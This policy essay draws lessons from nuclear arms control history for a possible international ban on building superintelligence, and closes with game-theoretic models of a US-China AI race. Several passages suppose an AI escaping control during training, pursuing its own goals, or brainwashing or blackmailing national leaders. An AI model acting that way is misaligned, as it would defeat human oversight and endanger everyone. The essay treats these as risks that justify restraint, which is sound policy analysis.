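By October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. When American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island, and for nearly two weeks they were close to war. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. He did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The crisis ended when Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

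The same events had frightened both leaders at the same time, and each had seen fear in the other's letters. This was much closer to mutual understanding than anything in 1946. They had also discovered how badly they communicated. One of Khrushchev's most important letters took about half a day to reach Washington, and he broadcast his final acceptance on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals. Thomas Schelling and others had suggested such a link before the crisis, but it took the crisis to get it built. The hotline cost very little and put neither side at a disadvantage.

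The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to permit. Kennedy had prepared the way in June by announcing that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes the general strategy, which theorists call graduated reciprocation, in which one power takes a small step unasked and keeps inviting its rival to match it. Khrushchev matched Kennedy's step within weeks.

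The treaty had other causes besides the Cuban crisis. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and protests against fallout had made atmospheric testing unpopular. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests. Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb, and Khrushchev had quarrelled with China too. The crisis probably explains why two leaders who had failed to agree for years suddenly wanted to. It explains less about the terms, which let both sides keep developing weapons through underground tests, and each later conducted more of these than it had conducted above ground.

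The Cuban missile crisis taught restraint, but it also encouraged the Soviet Union to arm. A senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American counterpart that the Soviet Union would never let itself be caught in such a position again. A huge Soviet missile build-up followed, and although some of it was already under way, the humiliation in Cuba made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue against it.

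### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty grew out of a fear of other countries getting the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The superpowers began quietly working together to prevent this, and serious negotiations opened in Geneva in 1965, a year after China's first test.

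The non-nuclear signatories of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the five nuclear powers to disarm eventually. This working global agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons came roughly 25 years after the first ones were built. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from acquiring the weapons.

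Mutual vulnerability is a persuasive but partial explanation for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1946 a halt to the spread of the bomb would have stopped the Soviet Union, but by 1968 it would stop only third parties. The Soviet Union was also determined to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons, and the treaty talks made little progress until the United States gave up its plan for a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet.

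The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the advantage of the states that already had nuclear weapons. Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that governments seldom agree to arms control that would weaken the strongest states, and notes that security guarantees made the treaty easier for weaker states to accept. India still objected to the inequality, stayed out and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Boudreaux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like and see a benefit in collective restraint.

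### Missile defence and the growth of the arsenals

In the late 1960s both superpowers were developing defences against ballistic missiles. Von Hippel (2013), a physicist who took part in later contacts of the same kind, recounts how American physicists persuaded senior Soviet colleagues that such defences would be futile and harmful. They would be futile because an attacker could defeat them with fairly simple countermeasures, and harmful because each side would build more missiles to be sure of getting through. Many Soviet officials had found it strange that anyone could object to defending a city. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, went to Moscow five times to make the case. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

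Few other episodes show so clearly a technical argument passing from one superpower to the other and ending up in a treaty. It helped that effective defences were extremely expensive and neither side knew how to build them. The two nuclear forces were also roughly equal by then, which made equal limits acceptable. The two governments did not need to trust each other much. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, observes that they reached their nuclear agreements despite mistrust and even active conflict. In 1972 the United States was still fighting in Vietnam against an ally of Moscow.

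None of this stopped the arsenals from growing. Zaidi and Dafoe report fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The American stockpile peaked in the late 1960s at about 31,000 warheads, while the Soviet one kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 40,000. The 1972 agreements capped the number of missile launchers but let each side put more warheads on every missile, and both did so. Fear of the weapons could coexist with an arms race as long as each side feared falling behind even more. For four decades, leaders who sincerely feared nuclear war ordered more of the weapons, usually on the grounds that a stronger deterrent would make war less likely.

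### Nuclear winter, *The Day After* and the 1985 statement

US-Soviet relations were very bad again by 1983. The Reagan administration planned to deploy more than 10,000 highly accurate warheads, and officials' careless remarks about winning a nuclear war had helped start a mass campaign for a nuclear freeze. In March, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, which was meant to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete".

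In the autumn of 1983, scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan published calculations showing that smoke from burning cities could block out sunlight over much of the world, an effect they called nuclear winter. In their main scenario, temperatures on land stayed below freezing for about three months. A few weeks later, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. In November 1985, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

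Reagan had already used almost exactly those words in a radio address in April 1982, before *The Day After* or the nuclear winter study came out. He watched the film before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent a nuclear war. He also mentioned nuclear winter in an interview early in 1985. The film and the science seem to have strengthened a horror of nuclear war that he already felt. That horror was also one of his reasons for wanting missile defence, which Moscow regarded as a threat.

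The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment completed three months before Gorbachev took power, predicted that nuclear winter research alone would not change Soviet weapons policy. The analysts reasoned that the evidence was not yet convincing and that Soviet leaders could see no sign of it affecting American weapons programmes. They also thought that Moscow was promoting the theory abroad for propaganda, and that Soviet scientists privately admitted uncertainties which they left out in public. Most of the Soviet work relied on American data and models, so its agreement with the American results was weak confirmation. The Soviet modeller Vladimir Aleksandrov had done some of the work on American supercomputers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016).

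The CIA analysts admitted they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed, and they could not have taken Gorbachev into account. He later said that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to act. But he gave Der Spiegel (2015) several reasons for pursuing disarmament: hostility with the West was a dead end, the arms race was a great burden on the economy, and nuclear war threatened all humanity. He also mentioned the Chernobyl disaster, which happened in April 1986. It may have helped bring about the missile treaty of 1987, but it came too late to influence the Geneva statement.

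Gorbachev's aversion to nuclear weapons does not seem to have come from close study. Historian Vladislav Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* describes a moral repugnance that may have left him with little wish to learn more about the arsenal than he needed. At a meeting in 1987, he apparently had to ask whether strategic missiles could be called back after launch. Gorbachev remembered an exercise in which he sat at a control panel and had minutes to decide whether to retaliate against a simulated missile attack. That exercise may well have affected him more than a climate model did.

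Scientists' influence is easier to trace in Gorbachev's reaction to Star Wars, Reagan's planned missile defence system. In 1983 Soviet scientists led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether its members had changed their minds about missile defence. They had not, and the two groups began to meet. The Americans hoped that their new contacts had some influence, but they learned that two of these contacts were advising Gorbachev only after he took over, as Kurokawa and von Hippel (2021) recall in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*. Velikhov and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's system far more cheaply than it could copy it. Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet programmes over the next two years.

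Gorbachev still refused to make deep cuts in missiles unless Reagan limited Star Wars, and Reagan would not. The deadlock broke in 1987. Congress had become sceptical of the programme and limited it to research. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, urged him to treat the two issues separately. Sakharov predicted that Star Wars would fail on its own. That December Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating more than 2,600 land-based missiles. On von Hippel's account, the scientists helped most by making an American weapon seem less frightening. His account calls for some caution because he was a friend and partner of the people he credits, but the dates fit it.

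In a second initiative, only one leader wanted restraint. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in July 1985 and invited Reagan to join him. Unlike Khrushchev in 1963, Reagan declined. His officials said that the United States needed to test new warheads and that nobody could verify a moratorium. Velikhov then let an American environmental group install seismic instruments near the Soviet test site, and when members of the Politburo objected, he told Gorbachev that the Americans had already arrived. The instruments undercut the argument about verification, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The United States stopped in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Congress had required a halt.

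In Peace Magazine's *Our common home*, a discussion with Gorbachev, the political scientist Janice Stein rejects the view, held by many people in the West, that Reagan's military build-up forced Gorbachev to give way. She calls the argument mistaken and its lesson dangerous. Gorbachev admitted that economic strain mattered, but his two predecessors had faced the same build-up with much the same economy and had not offered similar concessions. The strain gave Soviet leaders a reason to want cuts, but acting on it took a leader with Gorbachev's convictions and advisers.

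### What the agreements had in common

Most of the successes followed a frightening event. The Cuban missile crisis came before the test ban, China's first bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the US-Soviet tension of 1983 and then Chernobyl before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the failure in 1946 followed the most frightening event, the destruction of Hiroshima. A shock can get a radical proposal onto the agenda without giving rivals any reason to accept it.

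The balance of power had changed more. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the few changes that might have rescued international control in 1946. Parity is slightly too strong a requirement, since the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963. Each side's ability to do the other unbearable harm mattered more then, because it meant neither could expect to win by holding out. Rough equality became more important in the 1970s, when the two sides started to limit the missiles themselves and needed numbers that both could accept.

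American scientists were well organised in 1946, but they had no Soviet counterparts who could change Stalin's mind, and they spent much of that year fighting over domestic atomic legislation. Regular meetings between Western and Soviet scientists began in 1957 with the Pugwash conferences. These contacts clearly mattered for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and probably for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They mattered less for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where American and Soviet interests already coincided.

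The later agreements also left neither superpower permanently behind the other. The 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended with none of the banned type. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs last and kept the knowledge of how to make them, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb program before learning how to build one.

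There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions was essential. The later agreements also required much less than the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. The superpowers gave up tests in the open air, defences that didn't work and one class of missile. They asked other countries to give up the bomb but never agreed to give it up themselves. A ban on building superintelligence would resemble that scheme more than any of these treaties, because it would cover the most powerful technology that either side hoped to have. It would be easier in one respect, since nobody would yet have a superintelligence to hand over if governments agreed to the ban in time.

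## How superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other. Many of these works also list ways the comparison fails. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that governments make and guard for a single purpose, whereas AI is mostly software that private companies develop for almost every purpose. AI also changes faster and would be harder for inspectors to monitor, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Some critics conclude that the nuclear analogy is useless for policy.

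Hatz disagrees, because most of what these works take from nuclear history doesn't require the two technologies to be very similar. Some adapt concepts such as deterrence. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, or cite the Acheson-Lilienthal Report so that equally radical ideas about AI will be considered. Differences can also be useful to identify. For example, if international inspection worked for uranium partly because uranium is physical and radioactive, that is worth knowing before anyone founds a similar agency for software. Hatz's argument is persuasive, but she only included works that derived recommendations from a nuclear case, so her sample was likely to make the analogy look useful.

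### Making and using

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The nuclear taboo was much easier to accept because a state can have these weapons without breaking it.

The nuclear taboo forbids using nuclear weapons but not possessing them. A similar compromise may not work for superintelligence, because a system could escape control during training, before anyone had decided to use it. An AI taboo would then have to forbid building superintelligence.

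On the other hand, as Scher and colleagues point out, the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a threat that already exists, whereas their draft treaty would prevent one from arising. Governments generally find it easier to forgo a weapon than to give one up, and most countries have forgone nuclear weapons. But few of those countries could have been the first to build them, whereas either the United States or China could be the first to build superintelligence.

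### The lack of a Hiroshima

Nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do, so an AI taboo would lack the vivid association with danger that the bomb acquired from photographs, survivors and the death toll. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the current disagreement about AI with the world's united response to Hiroshima.

People who warned about the bomb before it existed did not achieve much. After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research secret and alerted politicians to the danger. According to Hatz, Katja Grace found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. His most famous warning, the 1939 letter that Albert Einstein signed, helped start the American bomb project.

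The response to Hiroshima was not very united. Most Americans approved of the bombing, and the taboo developed later, partly out of fear of fallout and of a nuclear war that never happened. Nuclear winter, too, has only been predicted by calculation. People can clearly come to dread something that has not happened, though it helps if they can picture it. An AI accident might help them picture the danger if it was serious enough to frighten them but small enough to recover from.

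### Civilian value

Forgoing more capable AI could deprive civilians of new medicines and economic growth, whereas they lose nothing when nuclear weapons go unused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes AI as combining the extinction risk of nuclear and biological weapons with the economic sacrifice that environmental rules require. Stigma is harder to establish when a ban involves such a sacrifice and the forbidden system would be a more powerful version of something people use every day.

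It also makes people less likely to want a permanent ban. The same paper examined how agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement deal with their own ending. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so it would need a clause with little precedent.

AI's mix of military and civilian uses also makes it easier to cheat on an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart and are used throughout the economy, so an inspector with enough access to catch a violation would also learn military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections carry less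 of this risk, because an inspector at a power station learns very little about a country's other weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers were still above ground. Leading states and companies could likewise agree on distinct hardware or safety protocols for military AI. This might work well for drones, but it would do little about loss of control, since a civilian laboratory that lost control of a superintelligence would be as dangerous as a military one.

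A better answer is to ban only the most capable systems and allow the sale of the rest, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows reactors but not bombs. Such a ban would give up any benefits that require superintelligence or something close to it, and nobody knows yet how large those benefits are.

### No visible line

The nuclear taboo and Schelling's focal point both rely on everyone being able to tell when someone has set off a nuclear weapon. A company, however, might reach superintelligence through a series of improvements, none of which looks very different from the last. Rendall and colleagues add that current assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong.

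Even the definitions of AI milestones rest on judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is trying to predict when AI will surpass human AI researchers. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team with no AI. No company is likely to face exactly that choice, so someone would have to guess what it would prefer. Current AI progress is also hard to measure. The update reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated Anthropic's recent AI progress at about twice its historical rate but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

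Without a bright line, outsiders don't know when to be outraged, and a developer can cross the line without realizing it. Rivals may also misjudge each other. Sarah Kreps argues that this period of uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because governments would reach a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Miles Brundage objects that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's solution wouldn't support a taboo on building superintelligence in any case, because governments would come to understand the risks by building it.

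Tannenwald argues that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was also partly a human creation. Governments could agree on a measurable limit for AI, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. But people rarely feel horror when someone exceeds a numerical limit. Most drivers who go slightly over a speed limit don't feel ashamed. The stigma might have to attach to hiding a large project from inspectors, which is easier to recognise as wrong.

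### Private developers

The nuclear taboo had to restrain a small number of leaders and the officials around them. Governments keep nuclear weapons under tight control, as Eoin McNamara notes, but they have less control over the companies that lead AI development. The experts who might establish a norm also have closer ties to commercial interests than the scientists in government nuclear programmes did. Once someone has paid for the first version of an AI system, others can often copy it fairly easily, which would make any stigma harder to maintain.

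In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) makes a similar point about how widely AI spreads. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Nuclear weapons have never spread through adoption by a rival country's software developers.

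However, a ban on building superintelligence would mainly concern the few organisations that can build the most advanced models, not the far larger number that can use a finished one. Companies are also vulnerable in ways that a defence ministry isn't, because they need customers and staff and can be sued. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep most breakthroughs fairly public. They also note that companies have joined restrictive schemes before, for instance to avoid losing access to lucrative markets.

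This advantage would disappear if governments took over AI development. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Military secrecy could conceal such a project, and its staff would find it harder to resign in protest or talk to a journalist.

### A lead that might last

The nuclear taboo benefited from the stalemate between the superpowers. If the first state to build superintelligence could keep its lead permanently, it would have no equal whose agreement it needed. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

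James Fearon gives the best reason to doubt that any lead would be so complete. He argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a country with superintelligence would still be vulnerable to nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear rival, it would have to carry out thousands of steps almost perfectly, without being able to rehearse the operation. The rival could deploy decoys, hide bombs in the attacker's own cities, or move its missile submarines to waters that anti-submarine forces can't reach, such as Lake Baikal. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

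Fearon's argument is strong on conquest but weaker on other routes to dominance. He admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he finds the idea of near-universal mind control fanciful. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is true.

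The leading state could try to calm such fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might show that it would not threaten its rivals' existence even if it had the most powerful AI. The rivals might need to trust this only until the strategic situation changed. But they would be relying on the promises of a state that might soon be strong enough to break them.

### The builder as victim

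One difference clearly favours restraint. A country that launches a nuclear attack suffers mainly if someone retaliates, but a country that loses control of a superintelligence suffers along with everyone else. That danger would exist even for a state with no serious rivals, because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the project or being brave enough to respond.

This danger to the builder could help a taboo by giving selfish governments a reason to comply and by making superintelligence resemble a poison or a disease, which people shun more readily than an ordinary weapon. Fearon notes that states are discouraged from using biological weapons partly because it is hard to keep their own people from getting sick.

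But the restraint only works on people who believe in the danger. By 1962 nobody in Washington doubted that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would explode. A laboratory director, however, can accept that superintelligence might escape control and still believe that their own laboratory is careful enough to prevent this. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even deaths at home may not stop a secret project.

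### Bans on making other technologies

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a ban on making something dangerous. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons in war. The convention (opened for signature in 1972) also prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling them. It has 187 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). No strong central authority checks on these states, and they rely mainly on national laws and annual reports about their own activities.

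The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. It gave up relatively little, since it had nuclear weapons and its generals saw limited military use for them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

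The Biological Weapons Convention did create some stigma, or Soviet officials would have had less reason to lie about their weapons program. It failed to stop the program because nobody could inspect Soviet laboratories. This did not lead to catastrophe because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. A secret superintelligence project could be disastrous even if nobody decided to use what it built.

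Human cloning is the opposite case. The ban came quickly and has apparently succeeded, but few people had much reason to break it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. By January 1998 the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol against cloning human beings, and many countries have since outlawed it. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. But no army wanted clones, the commercial market was small, and animal experiments suggested that many pregnancies would fail or produce sick babies.

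Scher and colleagues cite another precedent, the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before the weapons were widely used. It bans using and transferring the weapons but not developing them, and armies had many other ways to disable a soldier.

Some technologies disappeared without a ban. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens because they forget the weapons that nobody built. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though many need further research. They include nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, even after an attempt to ban it by treaty failed.

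It is hard to say how much these cases prove. Nuclear aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and no general needed a bomb of that size. In Maas's most impressive example, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, despite a powerful military incentive to continue. But several of those governments had a nuclear-armed ally that protected them or threatened to withdraw its protection if they went ahead. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could protect or pressure it in this way.

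Maas doesn't claim that restraint would be easy for AI. He notes that developers often abandoned projects that had a long, uncertain path to success and nothing profitable to sell along the way, or that belonged to a single institution. AI fits neither description, because several rich companies are developing it and it earns money at every stage.

### The time available

The nuclear taboo took decades to establish. Lifland and colleagues predicted in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A few months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

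They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Several simple extrapolations of recent trends also pointed to dates between 2027 and mid-2028. But in August, the most aggressive version of their main forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November, and they were not sure why it had been so wrong. An error that large is a reason to worry that AI is moving faster than expected, but also not to trust the new dates too much.

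Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) with Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, whereas Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagreed mainly over whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research without much more computing power or data. Erdil also thought it was too early to pause.

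If the AI Futures Project is right, an AI taboo has about as long to form as passed between Hiroshima and the end of 1946, when the Baruch Plan was failing. Erdil's median forecast allows 14 years, the time from Hiroshima to 1959. By then Dulles had given up his campaign against the nuclear taboo, but the test ban was still four years away.

The response to Dolly shows that a norm against making something can form within a year, at least when hardly anyone wants to make it. A norm against superintelligence would have to form about as quickly, despite far stronger incentives to build it. A deliberate slowdown would give the norm more time to form, but governments or companies would have to agree to it without the help of a taboo.

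## Whether agreeing on the danger removes the reason to race

The American and Chinese governments might still race to build superintelligence even if both believed it might escape human control and each knew that the other believed it. Each would weigh the chance of a catastrophe against what it hoped to gain by winning and what it feared from losing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not the other races. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather stop if it is confident enough that the other will stop too.

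### The two games

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces its subject with the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Police have caught two partners in crime, and each can stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Betrayal is the better choice for each prisoner whatever the other does, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

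Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the usual case for racing as a game between two states, then argue against it. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. With these payoffs, it wouldn't help for each government to learn that the other was frightened, because a frightened rival would still race.

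Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish a betrayal later. The threat of punishment does little to prevent a race if the first state to build superintelligence gains so large a lead that no one can punish it.

The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave will go after a hare. The game can therefore settle with both staying or both leaving, because in either case neither hunter would gain by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends heavily on what each thinks the other is thinking.

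### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

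Racing would invite an attack from a rival. If the project survived, its builders might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, overpower any army, including their own country's. Gaining such a large advantage would probably require very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own courts and legislature as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

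Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They think a "non-negligible" chance of any of these outcomes is enough for both countries to prefer that neither builds superintelligence. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should refrain if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect. The worse a race would be, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will refrain. In a compatible result, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

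But one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how two frightened states could still race. In it, the United States believes it could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, two outcomes it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, even if its officials dread superintelligence. They would stop only if they thought China was less than 10% likely to go ahead.

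The argument works best against people who want to race purely for safety. A state that only wants to survive would do as well if nobody built superintelligence as it would by winning, so even a small danger is a reason to prefer mutual restraint. But governments often want more than survival. If they also want the wealth and power that winning would bring, the danger has to outweigh those gains, and a "non-negligible" danger may not.

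### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 1 to each of two states, winning the race safely is worth 1.25, losing it safely is worth 0.5 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability p. If both race, they take more risks, so the probability rises to p + 0.1, and each is equally likely to win.

If only one side races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability p. Its expected payoff is 1.25 × (1 − p), compared with 1 if it also refrains. Refraining is therefore the best choice against a rival who refrains only if p is at least 0.2. If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 − p and the average payoff from winning and losing is 0.875, so each side expects 0.875 × (0.9 − p).

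| What happens | Payoff to one state | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It races alone | 1.25 × (1 − p) | 1.125 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Both race | 0.875 × (0.9 − p) | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Its rival races alone | 0.5 × (1 − p) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

At p = 0.1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets 1.125 instead of 1 if its rival refrains, and 0.70 instead of 0.45 if its rival races. Both states therefore race, accepting a 20% chance of catastrophe, although both would be better off if neither raced.

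At p = 0.3, the game is a trust dilemma. By refraining, a state gains 0.125 if its rival also refrains (1 − 0.875) and loses 0.175 if the rival races (0.525 − 0.35). If q is the probability that the rival refrains, the state should refrain only if 0.125q is at least 0.175(1 − q), so q must be at least 0.175 / 0.3, or about 58%. At p = 0.5, the possible gain is 0.375 and the possible loss is 0.10, so q only has to be at least 0.10 / 0.475, or about 21%. Above about p = 0.77, a state should refrain even if it is certain that its rival will race.

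Agreement on the danger therefore matters only if the agreed danger is large enough. In this example, persuading both governments to raise their estimates from 2% to 15% would change nothing. Raising them from 15% to 25% would make restraint possible, though each government would still need to be 76% confident that the other would hold back. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A government that took the typical researcher's view might well decide that winning was worth the risk, although the researchers were not estimating the risk of a race.

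The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in a much more detailed model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study. If it is high, keeping pace with safety becomes stable and racing together forever does not remain so. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, and the firms may race even though both would prefer not to, because one firm can't bring about mutual restraint just by slowing down. Patience favors restraint, since the risk keeps growing while the race continues. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

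### How the argument for restraint can fail

The two governments might not agree on p. Suppose one puts it at 0.1 and the other at 0.3. The less worried government will race whatever its rival does. The more worried government can work this out, so it compares 0.525 for racing with 0.35 for refraining. Its rival's choice therefore leads it to race too, even though it estimates that a two-sided race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe.

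Even so, the confident government expects only 0.70 from the race and the worried one 0.525, while mutual restraint would be worth 1 to each. Both could gain from a strictly enforced treaty. But they can't rely on an informal understanding, because the confident government would break it if it could.

Doubts about a rival's good sense can be as harmful as real disagreement about the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each suspects the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Some executives say they would stop if others did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a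 pause if he knew every competitor would join, and replied, "I think so."

A larger prize also weakens the case for restraint. If winning safely is worth 2 instead of 1.25, a state prefers to race alone unless p is at least 0.5. If it is worth 10, p must be at least 0.9. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases and secure their country's supremacy may value the prize roughly this highly.

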